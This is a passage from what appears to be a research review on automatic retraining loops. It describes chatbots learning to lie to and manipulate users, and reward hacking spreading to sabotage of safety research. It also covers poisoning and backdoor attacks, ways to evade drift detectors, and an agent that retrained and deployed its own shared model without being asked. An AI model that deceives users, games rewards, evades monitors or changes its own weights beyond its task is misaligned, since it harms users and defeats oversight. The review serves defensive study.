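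In both studies, simply dropping every patient the model had flagged worked better than any other automatic remedy. More refined methods that tried to pick out the false labels did worse. In the first study, dropping only the flagged patients the model was least confident about did worse even than dropping recorded deaths at random. On a credit dataset, none of the refined methods tested found the corrupted labels better than chance. The usual trial before release would not reveal the problem. Hospitals often run a new model silently, without showing doctors its predictions, so it can't change anyone's treatment during the trial.

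These simulations assume how often doctors follow a warning and how often that changes the outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated these figures for CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. In the simulation closest to CHARTwatch, one in ten correct alerts prevented the bad outcome. Each retraining then reduced AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time.

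That is far milder than the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 that Vaid and colleagues found at half the intervention rate, so an operator can't assume that one hospital's figure will hold at another. Colacci and colleagues found that dropping the records of patients who had an alert but no bad outcome might help. This would remove the prevented events, but also real false alarms that the next version could have learned from. It would not fix the errors that Adam and colleagues studied, where the corrupted labels are deaths. Someone has to work out how the model's warnings change care before choosing which records to drop.

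### Training on simulated users' approval

A chatbot's operator has no outcome as clear as a death or a discharge, and may train on users' approval instead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a retraining loop of this kind with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with other language models, which played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the new version held the next round of conversations.

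The conversations covered four kinds of use. In one, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to rate it poorly when it admitted the error. After training, it often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted approval for them. In the other two, it left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

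The original model did almost none of this, though it gave some bad advice and tended to agree with users about politics. The researchers did not show it examples of manipulation to copy. Its replies varied at random, and those that were slightly more flattering or evasive earned better ratings. Training made such replies more common, and the next round started from the newly trained model. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

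Because not everyone in a therapy conversation would reward bad advice, Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in that setting into two groups. Susceptible users had background text suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others rewarded sound advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something in it distinguished them from the others.

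Random inspection can easily miss a group this small. A better test is to send the same request with different user backgrounds and compare the replies. When Williams and colleagues did this to illustrate the effect, the model's advice changed with the description of the user.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user was susceptible. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. An operator that relied on these tests to approve new models would have deployed it.

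Filtering helped in some cases and backfired in others. The researchers used a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter could identify blatant harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed. Stricter scoring and training against the rejected examples sometimes helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best.

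Adding standard safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on the public tests, so an operator might conclude that the problem was solved. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning sign. When Williams and colleagues asked it to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

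### How far simulated users resemble real ones

The simulated users rewarded manipulation partly because the researchers had prompted them to. In the conversations about trying something harmful, for instance, users who took the bad advice had a good experience and rated later replies highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it shows what training can do if a few would. Given the 2% result, that is a fairly modest assumption for a service with many users.

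Real users also differ from simulated ones in ways that could reduce the effect. Someone who is falsely told that a flight is booked will find out at the airport, and may complain or leave the service. If those complaints reach the training data in time, lying about bookings becomes a bad strategy. A user who enjoys being told that a destructive habit is fine is unlikely to provide such a correction.

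Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues in which preference tuning led models to mislead paid human raters about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit, because a user's earlier messages can reveal what that person wants to hear, and models usually have no such information about paid raters. This argument is reasonable, but the raters' tasks had much lower stakes than advice about drugs or violence.

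*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which reports evidence from a live service, trained a reward model to predict how often users would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. So an operator can forecast quite well which update people will like, but the correlation doesn't show whether they like it for good reasons. The paper warns that the signal mainly captures a positive tone, and recommends using it to approve changes only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

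Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much more capable. They might recognise a susceptible user from fainter clues, or their safety training might hold up better, and results from small models can't show which effect is stronger. The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show more harm than in conversations of one or two turns. Longer experiments are needed to test whether a chatbot would learn to cultivate a user's dependence over weeks in order to earn better ratings later.

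### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one kind of conversation often carried over to others. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a broader version of this effect. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it by trial and error on coding tasks they knew to be exploitable, taken from the company's production training. The model learned to earn rewards without solving the tasks. It also behaved badly in situations unrelated to those rewards, for instance by cooperating with malicious users, hiding its aims and trying to sabotage safety research.

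Ordinary preference tuning on chat conversations only partly fixed this. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An approval check made up of chat questions would therefore have missed this misconduct.

Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using safety training that covered a wider range of situations, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third measure, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to break rules it has been told to follow also learns to behave like a rule-breaker elsewhere, and that the permission removes this association.

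The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was rewarded, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the effect arises in ordinary training. But it does mean that an operator who finds reward hacks, as Cursor did in Composer, should do more than correct the reward. The correction stops further training on the hack, but anything else the model learned with it may remain in the weights. The operator should also test behaviour well outside the affected task, and may need to return to a version from before the cheating began.

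### Agents that train on their own tasks

Training can weaken safety behaviour even when the tasks are harmless and nobody has found a way to cheat. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after self-training, in which a model produces its own practice tasks and learns from its attempts. This reproduces only part of a retraining loop, because each version shapes the data for the next and no person selects the examples, but the data don't come from real users.

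They tested models from three self-training methods:

- Absolute-Zero, which alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. The team tested versions built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.
- AgentGen, which invents environments and planning tasks. It started from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters.
- SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by concentrating on its recent failures. It started from a model with 7 billion parameters.

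The coding models became less safe on HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, and those built on coding versions of Qwen refused fewer requests for dangerous code. The AgentGen model got worse on a safety test for agents. SEAgent became less safe in most of the risk categories of RiOSWorld, a test of computer use. After self-training, it carried out some harmful instructions that the original version had refused and clicked on phishing sites that the original had avoided.

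To track the change over time, Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute-Zero's training on two of the 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe replies trended downwards throughout. An automatic approval check can miss a gradual decline like this if it compares each candidate only with its predecessor. If the check allows a drop of one percentage point per update to avoid rejecting versions over random noise, the share of safe replies can fall by twenty points over twenty updates without any version failing. A fixed minimum score would stop the decline at a known level.

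Some of the Qwen models were base models, which have had little or no training in refusing requests, so their results are weaker evidence about commercial assistants. The AgentGen result is more relevant in that respect because its starting model had received such training. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and the researchers tested the methods as published. Operators who add safety examples or stop training early might see less decline, but adding safety data worked poorly in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to test that approach.

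### Agents that change only their memory

Safety behaviour can also decline without any training. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a memory for storing strategies from earlier work. After three rounds of ordinary software problems, they tested it with requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In roughly a quarter of cases, therefore, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

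They also tested whether memories of past success could mislead an agent. They gave seven leading models records of earlier actions and their ratings in 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For example, a service agent whose refunds had pleased customers might offer a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated the highly rated action when it was against the interests of the user or the business. This is reward hacking with no change to the weights, but the researchers had chosen memories that favored the wrong action, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

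Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied memory alone and in more detail in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, saved short lessons from them, and consulted three relevant lessons at each step of later work. The researchers then tested seven models, with a memory filled in advance, on three sets of harmful instructions. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons.

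A longer prompt alone can make a model less careful, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra descriptive instructions of the same length to rule this out. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that five of the agents carried out in a version of the experiment where the memory kept growing during use.

| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Same length, no memory |
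|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length made little difference, so the content of the lessons must account for most of the increase. The lessons describe how to finish a task and contain almost nothing about when to refuse one. Retrieving more of them at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

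Part of the rise reflects greater skill. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that some agents had previously failed only because they formatted their commands badly. On the household tasks, this explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18% to 33% for the other models. Harm became more likely in these cases even though the agents were no more willing to do it. An operator who sees such a rise should look at refusals separately from completed attacks, because greater skill and weaker refusal need different fixes.

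The timing differed from that in self-training. With a growing memory, harmful behaviour rose sharply at the start and then stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, the models declined further, and none recovered by itself. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show whether changing the weights or the memory is more dangerous.

Changes stored in memory are easier to undo, since emptying the memory leaves the original model. But this also deletes the lessons that made the agent useful, so Zhao and colleagues tested adding examples of refusing harmful tasks to the memory instead. The agents then carried out fewer harmful tasks, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

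## Experiments in which an attacker feeds the retraining data

In the experiments described so far, nobody was trying to damage the model. But a retraining loop learns from its users, and some of them would gain if the next version were worse. An attacker can target three parts of the loop:

- The examples. A spammer can send messages written to mislead the next version of a filter. Safety filters are exposed too. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that poisoning 1% of the training data for an automatically retrained safety filter could make it block up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless query.
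- The ratings or labels. Here the attacker sends ordinary content and lies about it, like the spammers who marked their own mail as "not spam" in Gmail.
- The alarm that starts retraining. An attacker can set it off when the recent data are bad, or keep it silent while the model goes out of date.

An operator who protects one of these may leave the others unprotected. A filter for suspicious messages, for instance, won't detect an ordinary message with a false rating.

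### Why a loop helps an attacker

A retraining loop gives an attacker repeated chances to poison a model. The attacker can send some data, wait for the next version, question it like any other user and adjust the attack. If the developer trains the model only once, the attacker gets a single attempt and may wait months to find out whether it worked. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 60 nightly updates would give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since the attacker learns from failures and the operator may notice them, so this calculation only illustrates why the number of attempts matters.

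*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) distinguishes adversarial drift from ordinary drift. Shoppers' tastes change whichever model a shop uses, but the changes an attacker causes depend on the deployed model, because the attacker is looking for inputs that get past it. Retraining therefore changes what the attacker does next, and the operator can't treat the new data as independent evidence about the world.

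Some attacks work only over many rounds. In *The Like Trap* (2026), AI agents played the users of a recommender that chose posts similar to those they had liked before. An attacker planted 200 posts in five stages. The agents liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. The early likes seem to have led the recommender to show the later posts. A check on any one round would probably have shown only a small shift in taste.

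Retraining can also help the operator recover. If every run trains a new model on recent data only, poisoned examples eventually drop out of the training data. Attackers don't need much skill, as the users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 showed, but a patient attacker can do harm that is much harder to notice.

### Changing a model through ratings alone

A chatbot's user can choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but can't write the answer. This seems to limit what a malicious user could teach the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

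The simulated attacker worded requests so that the model would sometimes produce a false statement, then gave a thumbs-up only to the false replies. Preference tuning made those replies more likely, even when questions on the same subject didn't use the attacker's wording.

The main training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues first tested an attacker with privileged access who wrote false answers directly into the training data. After training on this data, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. When the attacker could only submit ratings, the rate in two-option questions rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with a stronger version of the attack.

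Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the 51% result suggests that the model had stopped recognising the claim as false, rather than that it had come to believe it. The 65% result is above chance, which suggests some lean towards the false answer. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%, but the high starting rate shows that the model was already unreliable on that subject.

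The attack on facts mostly failed when the model was asked open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. After training on sets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false claim in 16% of answers.

With code, by contrast, the model left out a basic security check on internet connections in 60% of its open-ended solutions when 10% of the standard 2,000 examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. If so, an attacker might find it fairly easy to make a chatbot more flattering or more likely to refuse, since chatbots already do both at times, but the experiment didn't test this.

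An approval check based on the model's general test score would have promoted the poisoned version. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it. In the ratings-only attack, its score stayed at around 60%.

Hillel and colleagues also tried a second method of preference tuning, DPO. They call its results comparable, but the figures they report, 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers, look considerably weaker. They simulated the feedback logs rather than attacking a live service, trained small models, and didn't test any defences, such as discarding suspicious ratings before training, which a commercial operator may do. The experiment shows that a model isn't well protected just because attackers can't control its answers, but it can't show how often an attack on a real service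 would succeed.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Supplying 10% of the retraining data is easy when the set has 2,000 examples, because the attacker needs only 200. For a service that trains on a million ratings at a time, the attacker would need 100,000 ratings and a large network of accounts to submit them. If a fixed number of examples is enough regardless of the size of the set, a big service gets little protection from its size.

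Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of about 1%, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time.

In the largest experiment on this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The models wrote gibberish after the cue and behaved normally otherwise.

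The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Retraining loops usually start from a finished model, so the smaller fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are more relevant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a cue was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the cue was absent, so an operator who tested refusals without knowing the cue would have found nothing wrong.

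Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction, while most ordinary examples concern something else and don't counteract the push. This is most likely to hold for a backdoor cue, which honest users never type, or for a claim about an obscure product. If thousands of honest people ask a question and rate the answers every week, their ratings would compete with the attacker's, and the attacker's share of the data should matter again. The fixed-number result is therefore weaker evidence about popular subjects.

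More recent work also shows that the effect of a given amount of poison varies. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and how far it is through training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), when the poisoned share was 0.01% or less, the cue worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the model's later stages of training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training.

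Adding clean data can also strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, each written in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they came from a copy of the model instructed to answer everything in German. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German and still answered everyone else in English.

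Their explanation is that the model needs contrasting examples. If every example is a list for Michael, nothing in the data links the odd behaviour to the name rather than to the task. Ordinary lists for other users let the model learn that the behaviour depends on the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce the effect.

Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with cheating on tasks. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating after an instruction that permitted it, similar to the permission that reduced wider misconduct in Anthropic's experiment. When the instruction was present, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions after training on these examples alone, and to 15.7% when the training set also contained normal examples. Without the instruction, the model behaved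 much as before. An operator who uses such permissions should also test the model with the permission in place.

### Hiding from a drift detector

Many security companies pair a classifier with a drift detector that flags new files that don't resemble the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked both at once. In their setup, the detector ranks new files by how unusual they are. Analysts inspect the top 500 and block any malware they find. The most unusual files also join the next training set.

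A malicious file must look harmless to the classifier and ordinary to the detector. The simulated attacker knew 10% of the original training files and could not falsify labels, so it submitted harmless files containing a hidden pattern to make the retrained classifier associate that pattern with harmless software. Malware carrying the same pattern might then get through.

On a set of Windows files, 100 poisoned files were enough for 87% to 100% of the malware to get past the classifier alone, depending on how the attacker had designed the pattern. When a detector called CADE was used alongside the classifier, adding more poisoned files could lower the success rate. CADE compresses each file into a short code and learns to rebuild the file from it. To rebuild many similar poisoned files accurately, it has to give them distinct codes, and these can't all fit near the code of a typical harmless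 file. CADE therefore learned to place files with the pattern further away, where they looked unusual and went to the analysts.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when the attacker altered malware without poisoning the training data. Larger changes evaded the classifier more often but could make the file easier for CADE to detect. Another detector, Transcendent, was much easier to evade on the Windows files when it used the same kind of network as the classifier. This is a reason to choose a detector that represents files differently from the model it protects.

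The results don't show that CADE is safe. Yang and colleagues retrained once, so their attacker could not learn from the outcome. In a running loop, an attacker who found that a large batch had failed could try a smaller one. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every file added for retraining came from the attacker, which makes the poisoning heavier than it would usually be. Finally, their attacker wanted to avoid setting off the detector, but an attacker who wants to disrupt the loop may want to set it off as often as possible.

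### Setting off the alarm or keeping it silent

Many drift detectors work in two steps. A warning makes the system start saving recent examples, and a full alarm makes it replace the model with one trained on them. An attacker who can set off the alarm can therefore influence when the model is replaced and what the replacement learns.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three kinds of harm. False drift can force the system to adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, contradictory data can slow or cancel the adaptation. Where people label only a few examples, strange new data can use up their time even if they recognise all of it as fake.

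Researchers tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams, including network attacks and sensor readings, with one to ten million examples each. In one attack, they mislabelled between 5% and 25% of the examples. The detectors performed acceptably with up to 10% mislabelled. At higher rates they could no longer identify the right moment to update, and in many cases the classifier's accuracy fell towards that of random guessing.

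The second attack inserted up to 100 groups of 250 artificial examples each, with every group forming a consistent false pattern. It did more damage than the scattered wrong labels, although it added at most 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the shortest streams. With enough groups, the classifiers did worse than random guessing. A consistent group looks like a real change, so the system retrains on it, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out or look like noise.

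False alarms are common even without an attacker. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods and found that one widely used measure raised frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 examples. A stricter statistical correction reduced them but often made the detector less sensitive to real drift. Engineers who receive too many false alarms may ignore alarms or switch the detector off, and an attacker could try to cause this. False alarms could also use up a fixed retraining budget, as they usually did with the error-rate alarm in Dasari's tests.

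An attacker can avoid setting off a drift detector by exploiting the way it compares data. Most detectors compare two time windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that such a detector cannot detect certain changes, however much data it has. For example, if two neighbouring windows each last a week, a pattern that repeats every week has the same average in both, so the detector finds no difference. The researchers ran each test 500 times on data streams with such patterns, and the detectors missed the changes almost exactly where the theory predicted.

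These blind spots mostly involve repeating patterns, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who moves slowly in one direction. Such an attacker can go undetected because each step is smaller than the random variation between batches. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measured this in periodically recalibrated panels of language models. When contaminated data filled a tenth of the recalibration window, the drift score was 0.036, hardly above the 0.033 that arises by chance. At a fifth of the window, it was 0.074, more than twice the chance level. Frequent updates can limit how long contaminated data go unnoticed, but can't rule out such data.

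One response is to limit how far a reading can move in each step. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested this on simulated attacks against software that schedules engine maintenance. A patient attacker who kept every step within the limit still caused a false alarm in 64% of healthy cases, compared with 100% when the limit was fixed in advance and ignored recent history. The attack took several steps, all in the same direction, which left a visible trail. The experiment did not involve retraining, but it suggests that operators of retraining loops should look at the direction of many small updates as well as the size of each.

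### What the defences achieve and what they cost honest users

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by when they act: some remove suspicious data before training, some limit its effect during training, and others use a small clean dataset afterwards to find and repair damage. An operator of a retraining loop has to run these defences again at every update, so any small harm they do to honest users also recurs.

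The most direct defense against poisoned ratings is to limit each rater's influence. Suppose five people score an answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 100. The average is 22.4, but the median is 3, so the extreme score has almost no effect. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that with existing methods, a single dishonest rater can push a model well away from what the group wants. The paper proposed a rule based on medians that leaves raters little to gain from lying. Given suitable data, the rule's results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and examples grow.

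Defending against dishonest ratings can make the model much worse when there are few raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any method which fully removes the incentive to lie must do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. Taking the median can also discard the views of honest minorities. If one user in five reports that a chatbot gives wrong answers in a regional language, the median rating may not change. The effectiveness of per-account limits depends on how well the operator checks who owns the accounts. With a cap of five ratings each, an attacker needs only 20 accounts to place the 100 poisoned examples that affected the model in Hillel and colleagues' test.

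Quarantine means holding new data back for a while before training on them. This gives the operator time to notice a sudden wave of similar ratings or to close fake accounts. Clarke and colleagues' results show that the method of testing the held data matters, because a suspicious batch might look harmless when a trial model is trained on it alone, yet could create a backdoor once it joined the normal training set. In one of their experiments, with 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. The trial should therefore mix the batch with ordinary data, as the real run would.

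Quarantine delays retraining. A spam filter that waits a week to learn from reports of a new phishing campaign leaves users exposed in the meantime. A week's delay in updating a chatbot's honesty or refusals usually does much less harm, so an operator could reasonably choose a longer wait.

Anomaly filters remove data that look unusual, or reduce their weight. Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector that does this, and it withstood attacks much better than the five standard detectors. Accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. One of its two protections worked best against scattered errors and the other against consistent false patterns, so the combination did better than either alone. But the attacks were not designed to evade this detector. The detector also depends on real change growing over time while attacks stay small and intermittent,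 and a patient attacker can imitate gradual growth.

A filter may also discard honest feedback that looks unusual, such as feedback from speakers of a rare language or from the first customers to meet a new kind of fraud, and the next version will then serve them worse. Filters also need to be very thorough if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Removing 99% of 30,000 poisoned examples leaves 300, more than the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

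Operators can also test each candidate on a trusted reference set, made up of examples that users can't influence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies this to filters that block harmful requests. After a drift alarm, people label a fresh sample of traffic, and the system tests the updated filter on a part held out from training. The update passes only if the filter still catches nearly as many harmful requests as before the drift and blocks few additional harmless ones. If no candidate passes and the labelling budget runs out, the automatic loop stops and the problem goes to a more thorough retraining process outside it.

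In tests with ten simulated attack campaigns, the alarm always went off before attacks reached 30% of traffic, at a median of 11.5%. This makes it useful against a large campaign, but the tests give little evidence of whether it would catch an attacker whose requests never exceed 1% of traffic. The limit on extra blocking makes the harm to honest users explicit but doesn't eliminate it. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a tolerance of one percentage point allows it to wrongly refuse 10,000 more of them.

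A trusted set also protects only against problems that its questions test for. Hillel and colleagues' poisoned model kept its score on a broad exam because the exam had no questions about the invented animal. Similarly, a test of refusals misses a backdoor if none of its prompts contain the cue that triggers it. An operator can make these gaps harder to exploit by keeping the questions secret and having reviewers write new ones on any subject that suddenly attracts many ratings.

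## Experiments in which an agent retrains its own model

Data poisoning requires an existing retraining loop, but an AI agent can retrain a model even where nobody planned retraining, if it can access the weights, the training tools and the controls for deploying a new version. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, is the most direct test of whether an agent would do this unasked.

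### A repair that replaced the model

Anyone can download and run an open-weights model. A company that hosts one itself may use it for several jobs. Irregular built a small system of this kind, in which one instance of the model powered a coding agent and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both instances loaded the same saved copy of the weights, so replacing that copy would change both.

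The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request to subtract 1.09 from every rating in a table and put the results in a new column should have produced:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application scored 0% on held-out kelp queries before the agent began work, so any later success had to come from something the agent did.

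Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools, the weights and the deployment path. It could have left the model alone and, for instance, added a description of kelp to the prompt that the application sends with each request. Instead, it traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further for this task) and deployed the new version, which then ran the application and all future instances of the coding agent.

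This was a single update rather than a loop. But if the agent stays on maintenance duty, the next complaint will go to an agent running on the retrained model, and may be about an answer that model gave. The company would then have a self-triggered retraining loop that nobody designed.

### What made retraining more or less likely

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application instead. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code repository suggested training. They less reliably completed the full update, which also requires a working training run and a successful switch to the new model. Their failures to complete updates are not a dependable safeguard, because they probably reflect a lack of skill, and a half-finished update could still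 leave a broken model in service.

The choice of kelp probably made retraining more attractive than it would be in most maintenance work. A model that fails every query in an unfamiliar language has an obvious gap in its knowledge, whereas many real faults lie in the surrounding code. But plenty of companies have internal languages and data formats that no public model has seen. For them, documenting the approved way to fix wrong answers takes little effort and makes retraining less likely, though it doesn't rule it out.

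The agent could have retrained its model without any wish to shape its successor, since fine-tuning is a standard way to improve performance. But *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this open-weights model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect future models, even in tests that never mentioned training. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it shared with its developers. An agent that reasoned this way and also chose the training data could pass on its own preferences, including mistaken ones.

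### What else the update changed

Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could memorize sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's update removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

Engineers can delete the line of a code file that contains a password, but a model's weights have no such line. They would have to restore a version from before the update and change the password. The lost refusal is consistent with the decline in safety that Shao and colleagues found after self-training on harmless tasks. A test of kelp translation would detect neither problem, only that the score had risen from 0%, as the agent intended.

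### Why permission to train and permission to deploy need separating

Suppose a company lets its coding agent run training jobs. This does little harm by itself, because nobody uses the trained models until they are deployed. The company also lets the agent deploy its work, so that its bug fixes reach users. Both permissions are reasonable, and different managers may have granted them in different years. But together they let an agent that was only asked to improve a translator train a new model and serve it to every user before anyone has examined it.

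Irregular argues that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering but together produce lasting changes that no one separately authorised. Instructions to agents usually specify an outcome but not a method, so "fix the wrong answers" doesn't settle whether the agent may change the model itself. Accountants address a similar problem by barring the employee who enters an invoice from approving the payment.

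Irregular proposes that the operator decide whether the agent's task includes changing the model, and control how the resulting model is evaluated and approved. In the kelp system, an agent limited to application code would have to stop and ask before fine-tuning. An agent with permission to train could produce a candidate model, but someone else would decide whether to deploy it. That person would need to test every service that shares the model, checking whether it leaks data or answers requests it used to refuse, as well as whether it handles kelp correctly. It would be unwise to let another agent on the same model approve updates, because one bad update would also change the agent that reviews the next. Giving the application its own copy of the weights would have kept the fine-tuning from affecting the coding agent.

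Controlling only training jobs would leave a gap, because an agent can also edit weights directly. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Critics objected that the researchers had not clearly separated what a model can do by reading raw weights from what it can do by running code, and that Astra had taken the same steps a human researcher would. Even if both objections are right, an operator whose only safeguard is restricting access to training tools would still be exposed to such edits.

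A model can also do this to itself, which *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) calls self-rewriting. According to *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), a language model became better at mathematics over successive self-rewrites. The same paper extends the method to agents that carry out long tasks, and points out that people can read, test and reverse each edit. An operator with a record of an edit can easily reverse it, but reading it is less useful, because a reviewer can't tell from a list of altered numbers whether the model will still refuse a dangerous request.

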